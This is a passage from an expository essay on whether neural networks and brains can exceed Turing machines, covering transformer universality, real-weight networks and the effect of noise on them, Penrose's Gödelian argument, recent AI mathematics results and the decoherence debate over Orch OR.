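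*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that a fixed-precision transformer can't be universal because its position markers, the numbers that mark each token's position, start to repeat on long inputs. Li and Wang use an explicit formula to change these markers whenever the context gets longer, and leave all the other weights alone. The disagreement is probably about whether a transformer with new position markers is still the same transformer. In any case, very little precision is enough. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the precision of the attention weights grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps, which is about 5 for a trillion steps.

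The universality argument therefore also applies to transformers that write out their steps, with the same qualification as for a laptop. A transformer with a fixed maximum context and no other storage is only a finite automaton.

Li and Wang go further and suggest that one fixed transformer could have a form of general reasoning ability, because it could run Levin's universal search. This procedure tries all possible programs side by side and solves any search problem as fast as the best program for it, up to a constant factor. That factor makes the search useless in practice, because a program of 1,000 bits gets only about one part in 2^1000 of the running time.

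### Running a universal program on an existing model

These proofs are about transformers that someone could build. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, tested an existing one, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001, without changing its weights. They also discuss state-space models, a family of recurrent networks with simple updates that allow parallel training. Research has found limits on what this design can express at finite precision, but they point out that these results don't directly apply to trained language models.

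They started from a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two tape symbols and translated it into a Lag system, a set of rules that operate on a string. At each step, the system reads the first two symbols, adds one or two symbols to the end according to the matching rule, and deletes the first symbol. The translation has 2,027 rules and 262 symbols. Only 16 of the rules add two symbols, but without them the string could never grow, so the system would not be universal.

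Schuurmans and colleagues put the rules into a prompt and gave the model each of the 2,027 possible pairs in turn, with its randomness switched off. The model gave the right output every time. Since every computation in the Lag system is a series of these steps, they concluded that the model is a general-purpose computer.

The conclusion depends on a loop around the model that stores the string, feeds the model the next pair and adds its output to the end of the string. Schuurmans and colleagues count this as an extended form of the way language models normally generate text. The process is also extremely slow. With a string of 100 symbols, one move to the right on the simulated tape takes 980,400 calls to the model.

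Their paper also proves that a 4-gram model, a table that predicts each symbol from the previous three, can simulate any Turing machine in the same kind of loop. Universality therefore doesn't distinguish a language model from much simpler systems, including ones nobody would call intelligent. The experiment does show that an ordinary language model can follow a long list of arbitrary rules exactly.

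### The case against current networks

In *The AI Race*, Sublime (2024) argues that current neural networks are a poor basis for AGI. The article, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, covers game-playing systems such as AlphaGo, image generators, and assistants built on language models. Sublime expects an AGI to be general, adaptable and creative, with common sense and long-term memory, and he blames the failings of current systems on features that all three kinds share. Sublime (2025), in the AAAI conference proceedings, is a reprint of the article's abstract.

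One such feature is that a network's input and output layers are fixed. Changing them basically means training again from scratch, so Sublime thinks a network cannot connect to systems it was not built for. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, could at first play only one of the game's three races, and only on maps it had trained on.

This is a fair criticism of AlphaStar, but a fixed interface doesn't limit what a machine can compute. A universal Turing machine also has a fixed interface, and it takes in unfamiliar tasks as data. A language model can do the same with a task described in words. If the model's output includes commands to a computer, it can operate whatever that computer is connected to.

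Sublime also observes that language models seem to reason well only when someone breaks the problem into smaller parts with intermediate prompts, and he treats this as a reason to doubt their reasoning. The results on written steps give a more ordinary explanation, since they show that any network of fixed depth needs intermediate steps for long sequential problems.

He also argues that learning by gradient descent is incompatible with symbolic methods, which would let people insert their own rules into a system and understand its decisions. The experiment with 2,027 rules counts against his claim about inserting rules, because the model applied them directly from its prompt. The experiment does not explain how the model reached its answers.

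The universality results help least against Sublime's objections to training. He points out that engineers need a numerical measure of success, which is hard to define when nobody knows the best answer, and that gradient descent requires this measure to be differentiable. He adds that training may settle on a solution that is only locally the best. The requirement of differentiability is weaker than he suggests. AlphaGo Zero, one of his examples, learned Go by playing against itself, without human games to copy. A win or a loss isn't a differentiable function of the moves, but reinforcement learning can still use it by making the moves that led to wins more likely. Many intellectual tasks, however, have no outcome as clear as a win in Go. For those tasks, the proofs show only that suitable weights exist, which is consistent with Sublime's objections.

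## Networks with infinitely precise weights, and what noise does to them

The networks described so far compute at most what a Turing machine can. The argument about the brain assumes that brains don't exceed this limit either, but Siegelmann and Sontag themselves raised a serious mathematical challenge to that assumption. The weights of their universal network were ratios of whole numbers. *Analog computation Via Neural Networks* (1993) showed that the network becomes a hypercomputer if the weights can be any real numbers, including numbers whose digits no program can generate, and nothing else is changed.

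### A library of circuits in one number

A circuit of logic gates has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length. Siegelmann and Sontag showed how to encode an infinite family in the digits of a single weight. A fixed network can then read the circuit for its input's length from those digits and run it.

They wrote the weight in base 9, using only even digits. An 8 comes before each circuit, a 6 starts a layer of gates, and a 0 starts a gate. The next two digits give the type of gate (42 for "and", 44 for "or", 22 for "not"). After that comes one digit for each gate or input in the layer below, which is 4 if it feeds into this gate and 2 if it doesn't. A circuit that reverses a single input is therefore 60224, and a circuit that computes "*a* and *b*" is 604244. The weight contains each code backwards, so a family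 that starts with these two circuits gives

$$0.8\,42206\,8\,442406\,8\ldots \text{ (in base 9).}$$

For an input of length *n*, the network repeatedly multiplies this number by 9 and drops the leading digit, until it has passed the digit 8 *n* times. It then pushes the digits before the next 8 onto a stack, which puts them back in the right order. The even digits leave gaps between the possible values, as in the base-4 code for tapes. The look-up takes 16 units. The part that runs the circuit has fewer than 1,000 units, and all its weights are rational.

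### What these networks can solve

If the number of steps grows polynomially with the length of the input, the networks solve exactly the problems in the class P/poly. A yes-or-no problem belongs to P/poly if a family of circuits solves it and the number of gates grows only polynomially with the input's length. No program has to be able to generate the circuits, so the class can include uncomputable problems.

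*Neural and Super-Turing Computing* (Siegelmann, 2003) explains P/poly by imagining an all-knowing adviser who helps a Turing machine. The adviser must give the same advice for all inputs of the same length, and the advice may grow only polynomially with that length. If the limit is *n*² bits, for example, the adviser has 400 bits for inputs of length 20. There are about a million such inputs, so 400 bits are far too few to list all the answers.

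Some uncomputable problems can be solved with very little advice. Suppose we number all programs and ask whether program *n* halts by entering a string of *n* 1s. Each length has only one such string, so one bit of advice per length is enough to give the answer. Broersma, Stepney and Wendin (2017), in *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices*, note that this version of the halting problem is in P/poly even though it is undecidable.

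With exponential time, the networks can recognise every set of strings, because a large enough circuit can contain the answers for all 2^*n* inputs of length *n*. Most sets need exponential time. Siegelmann and Sontag also thought it unlikely that their networks could solve NP-hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities, in polynomial time. An infinitely precise network might therefore answer some uncomputable questions quickly but still be slow to find such a route.

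### Where the extra power comes from

The extra power comes entirely from digits that no program can generate. If the special weight were √2, a Turing machine could imitate the network by calculating as many digits as it needed. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* ranks weights by how far a program can compress their digits. Networks with less compressible weights can solve more problems in polynomial time, and this ranking gives infinitely many levels of computing power between ordinary polynomial-time computation and P/poly.

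Martin Davis, the logician who named the halting problem, thought this made the result much less impressive. In *Precision and Turing-computability* (2002), he argued that the weights are in effect inputs, so Siegelmann gets arbitrary outputs only because she allows arbitrary inputs. He thought it misleading to describe this as going "beyond the Turing limit", as her book's subtitle does. *Practical Intractability* (2012) calls Davis's critique of hypercomputation the best known.

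Davis was replying to the mathematician José Félix Costa, who had defended the model. Costa pointed out that the strings the network receives are finite and ordinary, and said that the result worth discussing was the exact match with P/poly. He did not claim that anyone could build such a computer. In *The ARNN model relativises P = NP and P ≠ NP* (2013), Costa and Leong later treated the real weight as an oracle, a black box that supplies answers the rest of the machine can't compute. They agreed that the theorem gives no way to program the weights to exceed a Turing machine.

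The two sides were partly discussing different questions. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Davis (2004) quotes in *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation*, distinguished studying mathematical models that exceed Turing machines from studying whether such computation is physically possible. Siegelmann and Sontag's theorem is mathematically sound, but the argument about the brain depends on the second question.

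Davis's objection explains where the power comes from. It doesn't show that brains lack it, since nature might have supplied a weight that no programmer could. But an uncomputable weight is useful only if its digits contain answers to questions that matter to the animal. Natural selection and learning could favour only the finitely many digits that had already affected what some animal did, so all the later digits would have to be right by luck.

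A hypercomputer would also be hard to recognise. In *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, Davis imagined engineers unveiling one that prints an uncomputable sequence of numbers. However long people watched, they would see only finitely many numbers, and a Turing machine can print any finite list. In *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, Davis wrote that there is every reason to believe brains execute algorithms. He considered it unknown whether they do anything else, though he thought Occam's razor favoured the simpler hypothesis that they don't.

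### Do exact physical constants matter?

Siegelmann and Sontag defended real-valued weights by comparing them to physical constants. The movement of a mass on a spring depends on the spring's stiffness and on friction. Nobody can measure these quantities exactly, and they may not be computable numbers, but they still affect how the mass moves. Siegelmann later gave the example of the planets, whose motion depends on the exact strength of gravity whether or not anyone can measure it.

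She suggested that the same kind of precision might explain why biological intelligence was superior to computers. Her examples included noticing a tiger behind bushes from tiny hints, recognising a face as female, and seeing a tree in the dots of a pointillist painting. These tasks were hard for digital computers in 2003. Computers have since become good at recognising objects and faces in pictures, so such tasks are no longer much evidence that brains have a power that computers lack.

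Siegelmann and Sontag's proof also limits what exact constants could do for a brain, because the exact values make a difference only over unlimited time and a brain runs for a finite time. They showed that the number of digits used from each weight grows at most in proportion to the number of steps in the computation. At a thousand steps per second, an 80-year life allows about 2.5 trillion steps. For a network of about 1,000 units, some tens of trillions of binary digits per weight would therefore be enough to give the same answers as exact weights for a lifetime. Siegelmann and Sontag accepted that rational constants could likewise reproduce the behaviour of a spring over any finite period.

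Broersma and colleagues object that the comparison confuses a mathematical model with the thing it describes. Physicists describe a fluid as continuous, for example, but a real fluid consists of particles, and the description fails at small enough scales. Describing a quantity with real numbers therefore doesn't show that it has infinitely many meaningful digits. If a weight were represented by a position on a rod one metre long, changing its tenth decimal digit by one would move that position by about the width of an atom.

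Even if a physical quantity had infinitely many digits, a machine would still have to read them. Edwin Beggs and others analysed a range of idealised experiments for measuring a quantity more and more precisely. According to Broersma and colleagues, the time needed rose exponentially with the number of digits in every case. Costa and Leong found a related limit in neural networks whose units use the smooth S-shaped function common in engineering instead of Siegelmann and Sontag's function with sharp corners. An ordinary Turing machine can imitate such a network in a polynomial-time computation that consults an oracle only logarithmically many times.

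### Weights that change and coins with uncomputable odds

The connections in a brain change with experience, which suggests another way to get the extra power. In 2011 Jérémie Cabessa and Siegelmann proved that networks whose weights can change at every step have the same power as networks with fixed real weights, even if the changing weights are always rational. Later work extended the result to weights that only switch between 0 and 1.

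When the weights can change, no single weight needs infinitely many digits, because the information arrives over time. A weight that switches between 0 and 1 can deliver one digit of an uncomputable number at each step. The mathematician supplies these changes from outside as a ready-made sequence, which is another form of the adviser's help. Broersma and colleagues point out that the network doesn't calculate the changes or get them from interacting with a complex environment. If a program generated them, a Turing machine could run that program while simulating the network and get the same results.

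This reply also applies to learning in the brain. Synapses (the connections between neurons) change, but that makes the brain a hypercomputer only if the changes follow an uncomputable pattern that contains useful answers. If the rules for changing synapses and the signals from the senses are both computable, learning doesn't let the brain compute anything a Turing machine can't.

*Super-Turing Computation*, a page from Siegelmann's research group, describes a version that uses chance. All the weights are rational, but the network can toss a coin whose probability of landing heads is an uncomputable number *p*. It can estimate the digits of *p* by counting heads, but *k* binary digits take roughly 4^*k* tosses, so 20 digits take about a trillion. The network is still a hypercomputer, though a weaker one than a network with real weights. But only the coin is random. The units that count the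 heads must work without error, and neurons are not that reliable.

### Any noise leaves a finite automaton

Siegelmann and Sontag claimed that their networks were mildly robust to noise. For any running time *T*, a small enough error does not affect the result within *T* steps. But the permitted error shrinks very quickly as *T* grows. Each time the network moves to the next base-9 digit, it multiplies any error in the stored number by 9. To read the thousandth digit correctly, it has to start with an error smaller than about 10^−954. With an error of one part in a million, it can read only about six digits.

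Noise in a physical system doesn't get smaller for longer computations, so Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, kept the noise fixed. In their model, the system calculates its next state at each step, and noise then moves that state according to some probability distribution. The system only has to give the correct answer with a probability above one half by some fixed margin.

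Maass and Orponen proved that such a system can recognise only regular languages, so it is no more powerful than a finite automaton. This is true however small the noise is, even if the system has unlimited time and infinitely precise weights. The proof needs only a mild condition on how smoothly the noise spreads out the state, which held in all the concrete cases they examined. The noise in different units may be correlated and may depend on the system's current state.

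The reason is roughly that noise turns an exact state into a spread of possible states. Because the units' values stay within a fixed range, only finitely many of these spreads differ enough to lead reliably to different answers. Each of these can serve as one state of a finite automaton. The proof gives an explicit limit on how many states the automaton needs.

The theorem also covers networks of spiking neurons, which communicate by brief pulses, as most neurons in the brain do. A neuron either fires or doesn't at any moment, but the time between two spikes can vary continuously, so in theory one interval could store infinitely many digits. Wolfgang Maass had shown that this makes spiking neurons as powerful as units with real values if the network has no noise. If the timing is noisy, they too can recognise only regular languages.

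Noise also limits how much information a brain can store. Siegelmann puts the number of connections in the brain at 10^14. If noise left each connection with 100 distinguishable strengths, the connections could store about 80 terabytes in total. A million distinguishable strengths would make each connection 10,000 times as precise but would only triple the total. The figures of 100 and a million are only illustrations, but any fixed limit on precision makes the total finite.

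### Gaussian noise and forgetting

Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, proved a stronger result for Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, in which most disturbances are small but a disturbance of any size is possible. A recurrent network with this noise can't even recognise all regular languages. For example, it can't reliably tell whether an arbitrarily long string began with a 0, which a finite automaton can do by remembering the first symbol.

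The proof uses the fact that large disturbances can erase the past. Whatever state the network is in, there is some fixed probability *c* that the noise replaces the state with one drawn at random from a distribution that doesn't depend on what came before. Now compare two copies of the network with different histories, and give both of them the same next *r* inputs. At each step, the difference between their probability distributions shrinks by a factor of at least (1 − *c*). If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the two copies answer "yes" at the end, then

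$$|p_1-p_2| \le (1-c)^r.$$

Suppose the network has to answer correctly at least 75% of the time, a margin of 0.25 above chance. If the two histories have different correct answers, one probability must be at least 0.75 and the other at most 0.25, so they must differ by at least 0.5. With *c* = 0.01, the difference is below 0.5 once 0.99^*r* is, which first happens at *r* = 69. The network's answer for any string of at least 69 symbols can therefore depend only on the last 69.

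If the network has to be right 99% of the time, the limit falls to three symbols. Requiring higher reliability shortens the memory because even a small chance of erasure at each step soon adds up to more than the allowed error rate.

Within these limits, networks can be very reliable. Maass and Sontag showed how to protect a feedforward network from noise by multiplying its weights and thresholds by a large number. Signals then push each unit so far towards one of its two extremes that the noise rarely changes the result. A chain of such units can pass recent symbols along, which lets a network tell, for example, whether a string ended in a 0.

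### How much these results limit a brain

The theorem about finite automata rules out getting unlimited memory or uncomputable answers from the exact values inside a noisy brain. It doesn't imply that the brain is weaker than a laptop, which is also, strictly speaking, a finite automaton.

A finite automaton can still be complex. Maass and Orponen also considered noise that can't move any value by more than a fixed amount. They proved that, for every regular language, some recurrent network recognises the language without error if that amount is small enough. A network can therefore have as many reliable states as a task requires, provided the noise is small enough.

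Gaussian noise has no such upper limit, but the forgetting theorem still allows a network as large as a brain to have a very long memory. The example with 69 symbols depends on the value of *c*, which can be extremely small in a large network. The noise has to erase the past in every unit at once, because any unit it misses may still hold information. Suppose that a network has 100 units and that the noise erases the past in each one independently with probability one half. The probability that all 100 lose it at once is about 8 × 10^−31. For 75% reliability, the limit on memory is then about 9 × 10^29 steps, or roughly 3 × 10^19 years at a thousand steps per second.

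This is only an upper limit, and a badly designed network could forget much sooner. But networks can use the extra units to preserve information. Maass and Orponen note that most noise-resistant designs copy the same calculation across many unreliable units, since the average of their outputs is usually close to the correct value. Computer memory chips are also subject to electrical noise, yet well-designed ones keep their contents for years. The Gaussian theorem matters mainly as a limit on what a network can do with certainty over unlimited time.

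The evidence against hypercomputation by infinite precision is therefore strong. To hypercompute this way, a brain would need weights containing uncomputable answers, a way to read them, and neurons with no analog noise. Maass and Sontag consider noise unavoidable in any physical network, biological or artificial. But their theorem, like Maass and Orponen's, applies only to systems that fit its model, and neither theorem proves that every process in the brain is computable. Roger Penrose, for example, bases his case for uncomputable processes in the brain on a proposed change to quantum physics rather than on infinitely precise weights.

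## Penrose's case that the brain does something no computer can

Penrose argues from a theorem of Kurt Gödel that mathematicians can see truths that no computer program could establish, and he proposes a physical process inside neurons that would make this possible. The philosopher John Lucas published a version of the mathematical argument in 1961. Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

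### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof exact enough for a program to check any proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is that every consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statement about whole numbers unproved. Adding that statement as an axiom gives a stronger system, but the theorem applies to it too.

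Gödel found a way to write statements about proofs as statements about whole numbers. For a system F, he constructed a statement G that amounts to "F does not prove G". Suppose F did prove G. Checking that proof takes only arithmetic, so F would also prove that F proves G. This is the opposite of G, so F would be inconsistent. If F is consistent, then, it doesn't prove G, which means G is true.

Logicians call G a Π1 statement because it claims that every whole number passes some test a program can carry out. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is another example. In his *Foreword* (2012) to a book about computation in nature, Penrose applies his argument to statements of this kind, so it doesn't depend on exotic mathematics.

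### From Gödel's theorem to the mind

Lucas and Penrose reason roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that what I can prove in arithmetic is exactly what some formal system F proves.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is consistent.
3. Since F is consistent, its Gödel statement G is true and F does not prove it.
4. I have just worked out that G is true, so I can prove something that F can't.
5. This contradicts the assumption I started with. The same reasoning works for any F, so no formal system matches what I can prove.

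A program that prints one theorem after another is equivalent to a formal system, so the conclusion would apply to computers as well.

Most critics think the mistake is claiming to know that F is consistent. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) recounts that Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960 to an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman, which Gödel had also criticised. Putnam pointed out that Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true. F can prove this too, but it can't prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A person can do better than F only by knowing that F is consistent, which Gödel's theorem doesn't establish.

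Penrose's argument needs more than mathematicians' trust in their own methods. A formal system that matched a mathematician's abilities would probably be an enormously long program, and a mathematician who read it would have no obvious way to recognise those abilities in it or tell whether it was consistent. Experts have misjudged much shorter systems. Church published one in 1932 that Stephen Kleene and J. B. Rosser showed to be inconsistent three years later.

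Turing avoided this conclusion differently, by giving up the assumption of consistency, as *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) notes. A machine that sometimes makes mistakes, as human mathematicians do, is not a consistent formal system, so Gödel's theorem doesn't limit it in the way the argument requires.

Penrose lists this objection in his foreword, along with two others. The algorithm behind human mathematics may be so complicated that its Gödel statement is out of reach, or nobody may be able to construct the statement because nobody knows the algorithm. He answered all three in *Shadows of the Mind*. He argued that mathematicians can recognise and correct their mistakes, so the question is what they could in principle establish beyond doubt. To answer the other two objections, he imagined engineers who build robots that learn mathematics. The engineers would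 know the robots' learning procedure, even if they couldn't follow the result, and this would be enough to construct a Gödel statement for the robots.

Penrose's official conclusion, as reported in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), a paper sympathetic to him, is that mathematicians don't find truths by a method they could know to be sound. This is more careful than claiming that no algorithm could match a mathematician, because it allows the brain to run an algorithm that nobody can know to be sound. Penrose finds that implausible, because he thinks mathematicians' procedures ought to be knowable to them. But people often can't describe how their own brains work. For example, almost nobody can say how they recognise a friend's face.

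### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that doesn't require inspecting F to see that it is consistent. Suppose I am F. I trust my own reasoning, so I conclude that F is sound, and that it remains sound if I add the true statement "I am F" as an axiom. The enlarged system has its own Gödel statement, which I can now see is true. The enlarged system contains everything I can deduce from the assumption that I am F, so it should prove that statement too. But by Gödel's theorem it can't, so Penrose concludes that I am not F.

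David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the contradiction comes from assuming that I know my own reasoning to be sound, whether or not I am a machine. The sentence "I will never accept this sentence" illustrates the problem. If I accept it, it is false, so a sound reasoner never accepts it. If I know that I am sound, I can work out that I will never accept it, which means it is true. But then I have accepted it. This puzzle doesn't involve computers, so the sensible response is to stop assuming that I know I am sound.

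The logician Solomon Feferman found technical errors in Penrose's treatment of Gödel's theorem. Penrose accepted some of the corrections but kept his conclusion. Feferman shared Penrose's view that mathematicians don't think mechanically, but didn't believe Gödel's theorem proves it. Peter Koellner later analysed Penrose's second argument in formal logic. That argument applies truth and knowledge to statements about truth and knowledge, which easily leads to paradoxes. According to *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems*, Koellner thinks the argument probably has logical problems that can't be resolved, even if one grants that mathematicians are sound.

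*Is Mental Process Non-Computable?* finds another gap in the argument of *Shadows of the Mind*. A mind that could survey the whole procedure behind human mathematics could name a particular program that never stops, even though the procedure can't establish that it never stops. A human who reasons about such a mind learns only that some program of this kind exists. Penrose didn't show that the procedure can't reach this weaker conclusion too, so his argument doesn't reach a contradiction.

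*Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* reports that most philosophers and logicians find the arguments of Lucas and Penrose unconvincing but disagree about what is wrong with them. They disagree partly because the argument has several versions. But every version requires mathematicians to know that their own methods are free of error, and nobody has explained how they could know this.

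### Gödel's weaker conclusion

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew the weaker conclusion that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that no human can ever solve. If a consistent system F matches what humans can prove, then F's Gödel statement is true but humans can never prove it, which is surprising but not contradictory.

According to *The Code of Mathematics* (2018), Lucas and Penrose claimed that the mind is never equivalent to a machine. Gödel also believed that human thought is superior to machines, but he didn't think his theorem had proved it. Penrose's conclusion requires showing that humans can in principle solve every problem of the relevant kind. Past results in mathematics can't establish this, because mathematicians have solved only finitely many problems and many remain open.

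### The case from mathematicians' proofs

Kirkpatrick (2026) renews Penrose's case in *Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms*, published in *Frontiers in Systems Neuroscience*. Kirkpatrick argues that mathematicians can invent a new logical system when an old one is too weak, whereas computers have to stay within the logic of their design. If so, mathematicians can prove some theorems that no computer can, however powerful or well programmed it is.

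The main example is Kruskal's tree theorem. A tree here is a diagram of points and lines without loops. In its simplest form, the theorem is that any infinite sequence of finite trees contains a tree that fits inside a later one. Kirkpatrick takes second-order arithmetic, a system for reasoning about whole numbers and sets of them, to be the logic of computers, and claims that the theorem can't be proved in it. Mathematicians can prove the theorem in set theory.

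The claim about second-order arithmetic is too strong. Harvey Friedman showed that Kruskal's theorem can't be proved in a restricted part of second-order arithmetic, but it can be proved in the full system. More importantly, computers aren't limited to second-order arithmetic or any other system. A computer manipulates symbols, and it can manipulate the axioms of set theory as easily as any others.

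Kirkpatrick concedes that a computer can check a proof in set theory but maintains that constructing one is fundamentally different. Constructing a proof is much harder in practice, but a computer that can check proofs can, in principle, also find them. It can go through every string of symbols in order of length, check whether each is a proof of Kruskal's theorem, and stop when it finds one. This search would be hopelessly slow, but it is enough to refute a claim about what computers could never do.

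Kirkpatrick also discusses Turing's attempt to get around Gödel's theorem in his doctoral work, published in 1939. Turing started with a formal system, added an axiom to make up for its incompleteness, and repeated this for each new system, continuing even after infinitely many repetitions. He proved that these sequences eventually reach every true Π1 statement. He conjectured that they also reach a larger class, now called Π2, but Feferman disproved this in 1962. Kirkpatrick infers that the mathematical objection to machine intelligence is still viable.

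However, Feferman's proof doesn't show that mathematicians can establish the missing statements. Feferman also proved in the same paper that a stronger rule for adding axioms reaches every truth of arithmetic. Using this rule requires choosing the right sequence of systems, which no program can do in every case. Penrose's conclusion would follow if human intuition could always choose correctly, but he and Kirkpatrick would have to demonstrate that it can.

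Another of Kirkpatrick's examples is that programmers can often tell whether a program will stop, although no program can decide this for all programs. But people can't decide it for all programs either. For example, a short program could test the even numbers one by one and stop if it found a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and nobody knows whether it would ever stop.

### What computers now do in mathematics

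Recent AI systems are a more direct test of claims about what computers can do in mathematics. FrontierMath is a collection of problems compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the 43 problems of Tier 4. The model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The best score in July 2025 was about 5%, on an earlier set of 50 problems. Epoch corrected the collection in June 2026 because 42% of its problems contained errors. The test checks final answers rather than proofs, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the reasoning was always correct.

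On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, though a person still has to check that the Lean version states the intended theorem. According to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026), OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians outside OpenAI have had very little time to examine the manuscripts.

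These models run on ordinary computers, so even if some of the manuscripts turn out to be wrong, it is no longer plausible that difficult mathematics as such requires an uncomputable process. The models also make mistakes and can revise their work, which fits Turing's reply better than the picture of a machine that prints theorems from a fixed list of axioms.

But the results don't refute Penrose, who never denied that computers could prove difficult theorems. His claim is about everything that humans could ever establish, and about whether anyone understands a proof or merely produces it. A benchmark can't settle either question. The record of human proofs can't either, since a Turing machine can print any finite list, as Davis pointed out. If "understanding" means an ability that affects which theorems someone can prove, the progress of AI systems is evidence that it doesn't require anything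 uncomputable. If it means conscious experience, a machine might match human mathematicians without having it.

### Orchestrated objective reduction

Penrose thinks uncomputable processes could enter the brain through quantum mechanics. A quantum system can be in a superposition, which is a combination of different states. For example, a particle can be in a superposition of two places, but when someone measures its position, they find it in only one. Standard textbooks describe this change as a collapse of the superposition with a random outcome, but physicists disagree about what happens and why.

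Penrose proposes that gravity causes the collapse. A mass in two places would curve space-time in two different ways at once, and he argues that such a combination is unstable. The physicist Lajos Diósi reached the same estimate of how long it would last by a different route:

$$\tau = \frac{\hbar}{E},$$

where $\hbar$ is a constant of quantum physics and $E$ measures the gravitational difference between the two arrangements of mass. A larger mass generally gives a larger $E$ and a faster collapse. Penrose calls this process objective reduction because it happens without an observer.

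Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that the process takes place in microtubules, hollow protein cylinders that act as scaffolding inside cells. Their walls are made of tubulin, a protein that can switch between shapes. In their theory, many tubulins enter a shared superposition of shapes and carry out a quantum computation. Gravity then collapses the superposition, and the resulting shapes influence when neurons fire. They call the theory orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, because they think other structures in the cell "orchestrate" the computation. They also propose that each collapse is a moment of consciousness.

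In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński give the example of a superposition of a billion tubulins, which would collapse after about 500 milliseconds. If a tenth of the tubulin in each neuron took part, the superposition would span about 1,000 neurons. Its energy *E* would be about 2 × 10^−34 joules, roughly a million-billionth of the energy of one photon of visible light. With ten times as many tubulins, it would collapse in about 50 milliseconds.

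None of this yet makes the brain a hypercomputer. In ordinary quantum mechanics the outcome of a collapse is random, so Penrose has to add that it follows some uncomputable rule. The formula for τ gives only the timing. *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) points out that Penrose has not supplied a law for how the collapse unfolds. Without one, there is no equation from which anyone could derive an uncomputable result.

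### How long a superposition could last in the brain

Orch OR requires superpositions to last until gravity collapses them. Usually, interactions with the surroundings destroy a superposition much sooner, a process called decoherence. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated how quickly this would happen in the brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. If the neuron were in a superposition of firing and not firing, each ion would be in two places about 10 nanometres apart, one inside the cell and one outside. A single collision with another ion or a water molecule would destroy one ion's superposition, and such a collision happens within about 10^−14 seconds. With a million ions, the first collision comes about a million times sooner.

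Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated that a firing neuron would lose its superposition in 10^−20 to 10^−19 seconds. For microtubules, he considered an electrical disturbance in two places along the cylinder at once. The electric force from a single nearby ion would destroy this superposition in about 10^−13 seconds. Thought and speech take hundredths of a second or longer, so Tegmark concluded that the brain is a classical system for these purposes.

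Hagan and colleagues agreed with Tegmark about neurons but objected that his calculation for microtubules dealt with the wrong process. In Orch OR, a tubulin molecule is in a superposition of two shapes, and each atomic nucleus needs to shift by only about its own width between them. That distance is some seven orders of magnitude less than the 24 nanometres Tegmark assumed, which accounts for most of the difference between their results. They also treated tubulin as a dipole, with separated positive and negative charges, and allowed for the way water weakens electric forces. These changes raised the estimate to between 10^−5 and 10^−4 seconds.

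This is still too short for their example of a billion tubulins. They then suggested that a gel of the protein actin, together with ordered layers of water, could shield bundles of microtubules and increase the time to between 0.01 and 0.1 seconds. But even a tenth of a second would require about five billion tubulins to share one state, across about 5,000 neurons on their assumptions, and the shielding would have to protect all of them at once.

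| Calculation | Superposition | Time before decoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | A neuron firing and not firing | 10^−20 to 10^−19 s |
| Tegmark | An electrical disturbance in two places on a microtubule | 10^−13 s |
| Hagan and colleagues | Tubulin in two shapes | 10^−5 to 10^−4 s |
| Hagan and colleagues | The same, with actin gel and ordered water | 10^−2 to 10^−1 s |

Hagan and colleagues also noticed that Tegmark's formula gives shorter times at lower temperatures, although experiments show that quantum states usually last longer in the cold. But their corrected formula has the same defect, so their criticism also weakens their own estimates. *Quantum Models of Mind* gives other times for microtubules, 10^−9 seconds for interactions with ions and 10^−16 seconds for interactions with dipoles.

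Calculations that differ by so many orders of magnitude can't settle the question. Direct measurements would be much better evidence, but according to *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, nobody has demonstrated quantum processing by microtubules in a living organism, and no experiment supports long-lived coherence in them at body temperature.

### Underground tests of gravity-related collapse

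The most direct test of Penrose's formula would be to put a fairly heavy object in a superposition and time its collapse. Penrose and others proposed doing this with a mirror of about 10^−12 kilograms, whose superposition should collapse in 2 to 13 milliseconds. Nobody has yet isolated such an object well enough.

Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, looked for a side effect of collapse instead. In Diósi's theory, random collapses constantly jostle particles. This should make charged particles give off faint radiation, even when nobody has prepared a superposition. Halving *R*₀, the width over which the theory spreads out each particle's mass, increases the radiation eightfold.

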